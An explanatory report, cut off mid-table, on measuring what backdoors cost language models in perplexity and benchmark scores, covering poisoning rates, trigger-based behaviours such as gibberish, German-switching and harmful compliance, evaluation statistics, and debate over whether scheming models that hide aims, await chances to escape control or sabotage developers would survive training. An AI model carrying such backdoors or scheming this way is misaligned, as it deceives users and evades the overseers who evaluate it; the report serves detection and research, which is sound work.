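# What backdoors cost generative language models in perplexity and benchmark scores

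## What a backdoor in a language model is and what it might cost

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A backdoor is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a circumstance. On clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model should behave like any other model. Its clean cost is how much worse it does on clean inputs than a matched control, which is a model that went through the same training on the same data without the poison.

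Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an openly published family of language models, and continued training it on a mixture of ordinary text and poisoned samples. They wanted the model to write English until the trigger appeared and then switch to German.

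The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens or examples that carry the backdoor. In the German experiments it ran from 0.1% to 5%. The same researchers also trained models from scratch with a different backdoor, which produces gibberish after the trigger. They used 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. For a model of 13 billion parameters, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that is a poisoning rate of 0.00016%. For a model of 600 million parameters, which trained on less text, the same documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count examples instead of tokens, and when an attacker interferes with the training procedure, they count the share of poisoned training steps. Two papers may therefore report the same 1% rate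 for quite different amounts of poisoned text.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Suppose a tester gives the German-switching model 1,000 prompts with the trigger and it switches to German on 960 of them, so the attack success rate is 96%. The leakage rate is the share of clean inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears anyway. If the model switches to German on three of 1,000 clean prompts, its leakage rate is 0.3%. Finally, the tester tries 1,000 prompts with a string that resembles the trigger but does not match it. If the model stays in English on 980, its near-trigger accuracy is 98%. These invented figures describe how reliably the trigger works and how precisely training has tied the behaviour to it, but they do not measure whether the model's English has become worse.

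A change of language is easy to detect, but for many behaviours the success rate depends on a judge. For a classifier, which sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, the success rate is simply how often the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. Free text can be slightly or thoroughly toxic, so Fendley and colleagues allow a success score anywhere between 0 and 1. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues had another language model decide whether each answer complied or refused.

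### Where a backdoor can enter

Developers train a language model in stages, and an attacker can poison the training data at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, where strangers can publish and edit pages. In instruction tuning, it trains on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing them. Developers often get these pairs from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, but they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with web pages.

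Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. False judgments on prompts that contain a trigger can teach the model to favour the wrong answer on such prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring system is often a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's preferences. If the reward model scores some behaviour too highly whenever the trigger is present, the language model can learn the backdoor from it.

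Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, observe that attacks often target the fine-tuning stages, meaning everything after pretraining. They also cover attacks that place malicious instructions or examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. These attacks don't affect perplexity or benchmark scores for other users, because the model itself is unchanged.

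How much of the training process the attacker controls also matters. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the victim trains on tampered data with their own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the procedure and hands over a finished model. An attacker who controls the procedure could also train for good behaviour on clean inputs, so a small performance loss on those inputs in one setting need not carry over to the other. Developers sometimes build the same structure on purpose, by training a conditional model to follow one policy under a condition and another policy otherwise. One can measure its performance loss on clean inputs in the same way.

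### Perplexity, and three things the word refers to

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

The expression in the brackets is the mean negative log-likelihood per token, usually called the loss, which pretraining reduces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A model with a perplexity of 12 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it faced 12 equally likely options.

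Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, poison that raises the loss by $\delta$ multiplies perplexity by $e^{\delta}$, whatever the loss was before. For an increase of 0.01 nats the factor is $e^{0.01} \approx 1.01005$, so perplexity rises by about 1%. A model whose loss moves from 2.50 to 2.51 goes from a perplexity of 12.18 to one of 12.30. For small differences, each hundredth of a nat adds about 1%, but the approximation gets less accurate as the difference grows (0.1 nats gives 10.5%). A difference in perplexity points means little without its baseline, since 0.12 points is 1% of a perplexity of 12 but 0.1% of a perplexity of 120.

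Papers on backdoors use "perplexity" for three different measurements. One is clean perplexity, the exponential of the tested model's average loss per token on ordinary text held out from its training data. Because the tested model does the predicting, a rise over the matched control is a direct sign that the model has become worse at its basic task.

Generation perplexity is the perplexity that a scoring model assigns to text written by the tested model. Souly and colleagues used it to detect their gibberish backdoor. They gave each poisoned model the openings of held-out documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger. A large increase is therefore evidence that the backdoor works, not that it harms the model on clean inputs. They call the continuations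 without the trigger "control" generations, but these come from the same poisoned model and do not replace a matched control. Even on clean inputs, generation perplexity is an indirect measure of quality, because false statements can score very well if they are fluent.

The remaining use concerns the perplexity of the poisoned text. Zhao and colleagues list perplexity as a metric for generative tasks and, under the same abbreviation, as a measure of the quality of poisoned samples, with the older model GPT-2 as the scorer. The idea is that a meaningless word in the middle of a sentence makes the sentence harder to predict. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a defence called ONION relies on this. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), ONION uses a small GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the whole input, then computes it again with each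 token removed in turn. A large change suggests that the removed token was a trigger.

This last number measures how conspicuous the poison is, not how much the backdoor degrades the model. A separate network computes it, so it would be the same however much ability the backdoored model had lost. The word "stealthy" can cause the same confusion. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use it for poison that is hard to spot and others for a model that has kept its performance on clean inputs.

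### Two meanings of clean accuracy

In its older and more common sense, clean accuracy (or clean-task accuracy) is the share of clean inputs that the model answers correctly. The measure comes from work on classifiers, and Fendley and colleagues consider it appropriate only for classifiers. For other tasks, they propose a general "clean performance metric", such as perplexity or a score for summary quality.

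Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" differently. In their German experiments, it is the percentage of generations without the trigger in which the model does not switch language, or 100% minus the leakage rate. A model could score 100% even if it had lost most of its ability to do arithmetic, as long as it kept responding in English.

For a classifier, the two meanings are closely related. If the backdoor makes a sentiment classifier answer "negative", then a leak on a clean, positive film review is also a wrong answer, which lowers the accuracy score. But a generative model can give worse answers without any leak, or leak into German while still getting the facts right. The claim that a backdoor left "clean accuracy" intact therefore depends on which of the two the experimenters measured.

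### Why the cost matters to a security tester

Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor, because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions that a standard test set is unlikely to contain. Someone testing a model they received from others might still notice a side effect, such as the bad behaviour leaking into other conditions or scores lower than they should be, but attackers have good reason to prevent both. Zhao and colleagues make "non-destructiveness" one of the requirements of a viable attack, meaning that the compromised model should perform on clean samples much as an uncompromised one would.

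There may be a limit to how well an attacker can preserve a model's clean performance. Fendley and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher poisoning rate raises the attack success rate but worsens clean performance, often with diminishing returns beyond some point. If the trade-off is steep, a successful backdoor measurably lowers benchmark scores. If an attack succeeds at a poisoning rate too low to change the scores, good benchmark results are no evidence that the model is clean. Even a real drop is hard to recognise, because the tester usually doesn't have the uncompromised version of the model for comparison.

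### The argument that hidden dispositions use up resources

The other reason to ask how much a backdoor degrades a model comes from the debate on deceptive AI. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether ordinary training might produce what he calls a schemer, a model that performs well in training because doing so will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. A schemer resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is a circumstance, such as a real opportunity to escape human control, but no attacker put the behaviour there. It would have to arise and survive under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score, or reward. Some writers doubt that it would survive, arguing that a hidden disposition takes up resources the model could put to better use.

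In terms of computation, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model can perform only a limited amount of computation on each input.
2. A schemer spends part of it on reasoning that a model without hidden aims does not need.
3. This spending lowers the schemer's reward, or else training favours cheaper computation for its own sake.
4. Training presses hard enough for a difference of that size to matter.
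5. Training will therefore tend to select a model without the hidden aims.

The limit on computation is the least controversial part. Evan Hubinger thinks training is likely to produce deception, but in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he notes that a network's size has traditionally put a hard cap on how long its computation can run. He also grants that a deceptive model must use "strictly more compute" than an aligned one.

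Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning a schemer would need. The model has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it is time to defect, while people may be staging false opportunities to catch it. A schemer can also choose to sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, but doing the damage and concealing it takes further effort. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar conclusion, partly by definition. It counts only what does not contribute to good performance as misbehaviour, so any computation used for misbehaviour is a loss.

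Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that extra computation could lead training to select against a model. On the "contributors to reward" view, gradient descent selects only for reward, and wasted computation matters only because it makes the model worse at its task. On the "extra criteria" view, training favors fast algorithms as well as reward. Only the first view predicts a clear drop in performance that we might be able to measure, because on the second, training could favor the faster of two models with identical scores.

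It is disputed whether ordinary training favors models that use less computation. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues for building in such a preference by penalizing the average computation a model uses. It argues that a penalty on the most computation a model could use on any single input would not help much, since a deceptive model could scheme on easy inputs and stay below the maximum. A penalty on the average would count that scheming too. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* reports its author's disagreement with Hubinger over whether a preference for speed is at a heavy disadvantage in practice.

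The same argument applies to parameters as well as computation. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and Carlsmith finds it very plausible that an algorithm that needs fewer of them will earn more reward, because the rest can be used for other purposes. If a hidden disposition needs its own parameters, fewer are left for the task. Carlsmith thinks the schemer's additional reasoning might require some, and *Deception I ain't got time for that* gives the example of a built-in routine that checks whether the model is in deployment.

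Hubinger rejects this version. He argues that the extra reasoning takes place in the activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, and need not add anything to the stored parameters. If anything, he expects deceptive models to be simpler. An aligned model must store a precise specification of what its developers want, or a precise pointer to it, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, so training can produce one that takes little space to store.

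Carlsmith accepts that a schemer's goal may be simpler but thinks this saves very few parameters. For a rough comparison, he assumes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up no more than a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal left one out would save at most 0.0001% of the total. He also imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to play along with training, and does no useful work until it has decided, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. On these numbers, the fraction of computation lost is a thousand times the fraction of parameters saved.

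He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the scheming in parallel with useful work. It might also store the conclusion that it should perform well in training and never derive it again, which would use storage instead of computation.

Carlsmith is unsure of his argument's remaining premise, which concerns the strength of training. Differences of 0.1% or less could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developers happen to stop training. He calls this looseness "slack", and he is more hopeful about avoiding schemers where training leaves little of it and puts models under strong pressure to perform optimally.

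## How to measure the cost: control model, metrics and sample size

Carlsmith roughly estimates that a schemer loses 0.1% of its computation. Nobody knows how that would affect benchmark scores, but a drop of similar size would be too small to detect in most published comparisons. Testers can easily miss even much larger losses, or find them where there are none. To find out whether a backdoor has made a model worse, they should train a matched control, confirm that the backdoor works, choose metrics that could reveal a loss, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the differences with intervals.

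### The control and the backdoor

The control should start from the same parameters as the poisoned model and go through the same training with the same settings. If the poisoning happens during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning is not a matched control, because it skipped that stage.

The tester also has to decide whether to replace the poison with clean data in the control model's training set. With replacement, the two training sets are equally long, but the measured performance loss includes whatever the poisoned model would have learned from the extra clean data. Without replacement, both models train on the same clean data, but the control trains for fewer steps. The choice hardly matters when the poisoning rate is 0.1%, but it may matter when 10% of a fine-tuning set is poison.

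Attackers often add other training examples along with the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues wanted a model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, so for every poisoned example they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. A control trained on neither kind of example differs from the poisoned model in two ways, so we can't tell which difference caused a change. A stricter control would be trained on the added refusal examples but not the poisoned ones.

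Next, the tester confirms that the backdoor works. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to install the backdoor and 250 were enough. A model trained with only 100 might perform no worse on clean inputs, but that wouldn't show whether a working backdoor lowers performance. The tester should measure attack success on the same version of the model they benchmark, because further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

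### What each metric can detect

Clean perplexity is a sensitive general measure because every token of held-out text contributes a graded score. But it averages over all kinds of text, so a loss confined to one skill, such as arithmetic, can have little effect on it. It is also harder to interpret after fine-tuning, which can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text whether or not the data contain poison.

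Clean perplexity can also miss leakage that users would notice. Suppose that at every token of clean text, a backdoored model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to starting its gibberish and otherwise predicts exactly as the control does. Its loss rises by $-\ln(1-0.0001)$, or about 0.0001 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.01%. Yet the chance that the gibberish starts at least once in a 1,000-token answer is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%.

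Generation perplexity is better at detecting this kind of leak. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was above 100. On prompts without the trigger, their poisoned models were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones by this measure. They concluded that the attack does not affect general capabilities, but a fluency test is too narrow to support that conclusion.

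Multiple-choice benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, but the score also depends on how the tester extracts the answer. Some testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Others have the model generate text and search it for a letter, so a correct answer without its letter gets no credit.

Scoring each answer as right or wrong also discards information. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy with a score based on the model's loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores across models trained on different data by the fluctuation in a single model's score late in training. For models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, was 6.6 for accuracy and 44.8 for the loss-based score. A tester with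 access to the model's probabilities can therefore detect differences that accuracy would hide, although a slightly lower probability for the right answer may not change any answer a user sees.

Instruction-following tests check whether an answer meets explicit demands, such as a word limit or a required format. They would catch the missing letter, but a model can meet every demand and still be wrong. For a fine-tuned model, the tester should also include tasks that the training data did not cover, because performance can drop on auxiliary tasks even when accuracy on the main task does not.

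Refusals of harmless requests need a separate test, especially when the backdoor concerns safety. Science questions rarely provoke refusals, so a model could refuse many more harmless requests without scoring lower on a science benchmark. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless questions that look harmful, and the tester counts how many of these the model refuses to answer.

A model can do well on the leakage rate but worse on near-trigger accuracy. Souly and colleagues benchmarked a fine-tuned model that never complied with harmful requests in their clean test but had a near-trigger accuracy of only 93%. Ordinary prompts seldom contain a string that resembles the trigger, so these errors would have little effect on most users or on any benchmark score.

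### Why a benchmark near chance cannot reveal a loss

On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model gets some answers right by guessing. If it can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

If $k$ is close to zero, the model has almost nothing to lose, and its score stays near $1/m$ whatever the backdoor has done.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed for their initial parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options, the models averaged 25.86%. By the formula above, they could answer about 1.1% of the questions. A backdoor that wiped out all of this knowledge would have lowered their average score by 0.86 points. The standard deviation across the ten models was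 0.49 points, so the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a drop of 0.86 would have looked much like the effect of changing the seed.

This score understates the models' ability. Madaan and colleagues also tried a "cloze" version, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The same ten models averaged 37.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If a backdoor removed a tenth of their margin over chance, the score would fall by 1.2 points, ten times that standard deviation.

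The cloze version isn't always the better choice. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% on standard MMLU and 60.6% on the cloze version. The control needs to score well above chance in the format the tester uses. If poisoned and clean models both score near chance, as they did on the LogiQA benchmark in Souly and colleagues' tests of Pythia, their similar scores are very weak evidence that the poison did no harm.

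### Questions, seeds and intervals

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The unpaired standard error of the difference between models A and B is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference.

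When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a paired analysis, which computes the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose a control gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the poisoned model gets 780. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. If only the control is right on 80 of the questions and only the poisoned model is right on 60, the paired standard error is 1.2 points, and the interval for the difference (poisoned minus control) runs from −4.3 to +0.3 points. The tester needs to keep both models' results for every question, because the paired standard error can't be calculated from the two totals.

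*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to three or more models answering the same questions, such as an original model, its control and a poisoned version. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, are not independent, and the standard error has to allow for that. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP.

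Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = V\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. $V$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Part of it reflects true differences between the models, and part comes from randomness in their answers, which shrinks when the tester samples several answers per question. In Miller's example, $V$ is 1/9 and the answers have no randomness. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 970 questions. On the same assumptions, a 1-point difference takes about 8,700, and 100 questions are enough only for differences above 9 points.

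Scores on small benchmarks can also vary widely between runs of the same model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed for generating answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the benchmarks has 30 problems, so each correct answer adds more than 3 points.

The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the usual interval shrinks to a point, as if the rate were known exactly, which is a particular problem for leakage rates. If a tester sees no leaks in 100 clean prompts, the usual interval runs from 0 to 0%, whereas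 the Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend runs from 0 to 3.7%.

Setting the sampling temperature to 0 removes the randomness in the answers, because the model then always picks its most probable token. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce variance, because it can bias the score or move the variation from the answers to the questions, where repeated sampling can't reduce it. He prefers to average several answers per question or, where possible, to use the probability of the correct answer directly.

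All these intervals describe two particular models. Measuring the poison's general effect requires training several models of each kind, because the same training procedure produces different models with different seeds. Madaan and colleagues found that variation between seeds was usually smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but they kept the order of the training data fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied both the data order and the starting values of the fine-tuned parameters, and found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five fine-tuning seeds on the reasoning task COPA, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

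Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute, but the noise can be estimated with less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. Scores on an easier set of science questions ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%, while the average over ten benchmarks ranged only from 55.5% to 55.7%. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores differ widely between seeds also tend to fluctuate a lot near the end of a single run. Over the last 30 saved versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points. A 1-point drop between one control and one poisoned model would be unremarkable on such a benchmark.

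### Four sources of apparent cost

Even a reliable difference can have several causes. Poison may displace clean data, fine-tuning of any kind may do damage, the backdoor behavior may leak onto clean inputs, or the backdoor may interfere with the model's other abilities or use some of its capacity. It helps to separate these causes, though this working division is the report's own.

One can estimate the effect of displaced data from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and its number of training tokens $D$. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted a widely used one. In their version, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data is

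$$2085.43 \times D^{-0.3658}.$$

The rest of the loss is a constant plus a term for the number of parameters, and displacing data changes neither. For 100 billion tokens, the data term is 0.197 nats. If poison replaces 0.1% of those tokens, the term grows by a factor of $0.999^{-0.3658}$, or about 1.00037, so the loss rises by 0.00007 nats. The original coefficients from Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed the formula, give an increase of 0.00009 nats. Both figures round to 0.0001 nats, which raises perplexity by about 0.01%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, both sets of coefficients give an increase of about 0.004 nats.

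These figures are slopes of a fitted curve, not observed differences. Besiroglu and colleagues read their data off a published graph, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01 nats. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the formula does not extend well to training far beyond 100 tokens per parameter. The calculation also assumes that the model learns nothing useful from the poison, although poisoned documents often contain some ordinary text. The estimate is still useful for comparison. If a model with 0.1% poison had a loss 0.01 nats higher than its control, displaced data would explain only about a hundredth of the gap.

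Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can weaken abilities those examples don't cover, whether or not the data is poisoned. A control model fine-tuned the same way without the poison has similar damage, so most of it cancels in the comparison. If the tester uses the original model as the baseline instead, all of the damage is attributed to the backdoor.

Leakage lowers accuracy by turning correct answers into wrong ones. A model that leaks on 0.3% of clean inputs can lose at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy this way. The tester can estimate the loss from leakage by counting the wrong answers that show the backdoor behaviour.

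The rest of the performance drop comes from interference, where training on the backdoor overwrites something useful, and from the capacity the backdoor takes up, if the argument about limited resources is right. No metric isolates these two effects, so the tester has to subtract the other effects from the total drop. A model trained on the same triggers followed by ordinary text would be a useful additional control, because it would give up a similar amount of clean data but have no hidden behaviour to store.

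### A worked example

A comparison by Souly and colleagues shows how much the measured cost of a backdoor depends on the baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The resulting model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. They compared it with the original model and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the models wrote out their answers at temperature 0.

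The table gives their results in percent and the differences in percentage points. The first three rows show accuracy on two sets of science questions and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The last row shows the share of XSTest questions that the model refused. The 95% intervals come from the unpaired formula above.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison | Poisoned minus original | Poisoned minus control (95% interval) |
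|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95 | 50 | 75 | −20 | +25 (12 to 38) |
| ARC-Challenge | 84 | 41 | 54 | −30 | +13 (−1 to 27) |
| PIQA | 76 | 58 | 69 | −7 | +11 (−2 to 24) |
| XSTest refusals | 6 | 29 | 39 | +33 | +10 (−3 to 23) |

Someone who compared the poisoned model with the original would conclude that the backdoor cost 20 points on ARC-Easy. Against the control, the poisoned model is 25 points better. The standard error of this difference is

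$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{100}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{100}} \approx 0.066,$$

or 6.6 points, so the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The intervals for ARC-Challenge and PIQA include zero, but their differences point the same way.

A backdoor is unlikely to have improved a model's grasp of science, and Souly and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations. Their fine-tuning data contained free-form answers and no multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning, the models had difficulty answering with a letter and might instead explain the answer or discuss why other options were wrong. Part of the drop from 95% therefore comes from answers in the wrong format, but the table doesn't show how much. A tester could find out by counting the answers without a usable letter, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

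They suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. Their rule for composing datasets supports this: a set with 100 poisoned examples also contains 100 refused harmful requests and 800 ordinary examples, while a set with no poison contains 1,000 ordinary examples. If they built the control by this rule, the two training sets differed in refusals and ordinary examples as well as poison. The control is a much better baseline than the original model, but the 25 points don't measure the effect of the backdoor alone.

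The measured increase in refusals also depends on the baseline. The poisoned model refused 39% of the XSTest questions, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for the control. The 10-point difference between the poisoned model and the control has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is within sampling error. A paired analysis might change this conclusion. If the two models' refusals had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error would fall to 4.7 points and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. Even then, the refusals in the poisoned training set could have caused the difference, rather than the backdoor.

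The experiment used one model per condition, and the researchers picked the poisoned one at random from those they had trained. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, which could be large if only some runs make the model stop answering with a letter. In their main text, Souly and colleagues say that the poisoned model "performs similarly" to the unpoisoned one. The accuracy results show no sign of a loss against the control, but they are weak evidence that the two models are similar, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to 23 points in needless refusals.

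### Reading a claim of "no degradation"

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large, particularly in a small test. To support a claim of no degradation, a researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 2 points, and then show that the confidence interval excludes any greater loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check for false alarms. It cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

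A reader can check such a claim with a few questions:

- Did the baseline model go through the same training without the poison, or is it the original model?
- Did the backdoor work in the same version of the model that the researchers benchmarked?
- Does "clean accuracy" refer to correct answers or to the absence of the backdoor behaviour?
- Did the control score well above chance, and could both models handle the answer format?
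- Do the metrics cover the abilities that the poisoned data could plausibly affect, including willingness to answer harmless requests?
- How many questions did each benchmark have, and how many models did the researchers train per condition?
- What is the largest loss that the interval for the difference still allows?

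## The cost of poisoned pretraining data

Poisoning pretraining data replaces very little ordinary text. By the scaling law from the previous section, replacing 0.1% of 100 billion tokens raises the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a nat. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in the training data of their largest model, the increase is less than a ten-millionth of a nat. No benchmark could detect either change. If a backdoor from pretraining makes a model noticeably worse, the cause must therefore be leakage or interference with the model's other abilities.

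To find out whether this happens, researchers need a control model pretrained without the poison, and pretraining is expensive. Each of the largest models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and those models have only 4 billion parameters. Researchers have saved money by training one control for many poisoned models, using an existing public model as the control, or training no control. The strength of their evidence depends largely on which of these they chose.

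### Fluency without the trigger

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first test of whether an attacker can compromise a language model during pretraining. They tested whether the poison's effects would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Using code from OLMo, an openly published family of language models, they built models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset.

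The researchers tested three backdoors in separate models at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. One made the model write gibberish after the trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's answers for every user, so it was not a backdoor. They also trained an unpoisoned model of each size and put all the models through the same chat training.

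The controls were therefore good, but the test on clean inputs was the narrow one described in the previous section. Without the trigger, answers from the models with the gibberish backdoor exceeded a perplexity of 100 no more often than answers from the unpoisoned models. That threshold is coarse, equivalent to an average loss of 4.6 nats per token. If poisoning had raised the perplexity of typical answers from 10 to 60, they would have been much less fluent but still passed. The result shows only that gibberish rarely leaked into ordinary answers. The researchers already had the text needed to compare average perplexities, which would have revealed smaller losses.

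Zhang and colleagues published this comparison only for the gibberish backdoor. A model that has learned to repeat its prompt after a trigger might also occasionally repeat it without the trigger. A perplexity test would probably miss this, because a repeated prompt is usually fluent.

A year later, Souly and colleagues ran a much larger set of pretraining experiments, but these provide even less evidence of how much poisoning harms performance on clean inputs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each, so all 72 models had poison in their training data.

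Perplexity was only a measure of whether the backdoor worked. By the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, it was more than 200 points higher with the trigger than without it. A general loss of fluency would barely change this difference. For example, if poisoning had raised the perplexity of untriggered text from 15 to 25, and triggered text scored 300, the difference would be 275 instead of 285, which would look like a slightly weaker attack.

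The 24 models trained on only 100 poisoned documents could serve as a rough control, because the backdoor did not work in them. If a working backdoor harms fluency, untriggered text from the 24 models trained on 500 should have a higher perplexity. However, Souly and colleagues plotted only the differences in perplexity between triggered and untriggered text, not the perplexities themselves.

### Benchmark scores after pretraining

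Zhang and colleagues also ran eight standard benchmarks. In an appendix, they report no significant differences for poisoned models, but the accompanying table contains only unpoisoned ones. The table is meant to show how much ability the models lost by training on 5% of the data. The average score rises from 47% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest, while the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reaches 63%.

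Even a full table would have had limited value, because the unpoisoned models did little better than chance on half of the benchmarks. They scored 18% to 25% on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where most questions have four options, 50% to 55% on WinoGrande, which has two options, and 53% to 61% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the largest models did worst. A backdoor could hardly have lowered these scores. Only the other four benchmarks, such as the science questions in SciQ (75% to 82%), had scores high enough for a loss to show. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models covering seven poisoning settings, which would let others publish the missing scores.

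Souly and colleagues published benchmark scores for one poisoned model from their German-switching experiments. They took the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters after 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, then trained it for five steps on poisoned text and another 995 on clean text, so that it finished with the same number of steps as the public version. They used the public version as the control and reran the benchmarks on it themselves.

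The table shows accuracy in percent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, and in LogiQA, it answers logic problems. WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

| Benchmark | Clean Pythia | Backdoored Pythia | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9 | 32.6 | −0.3 |
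| ARC-Easy | 68.5 | 68.7 | +0.2 |
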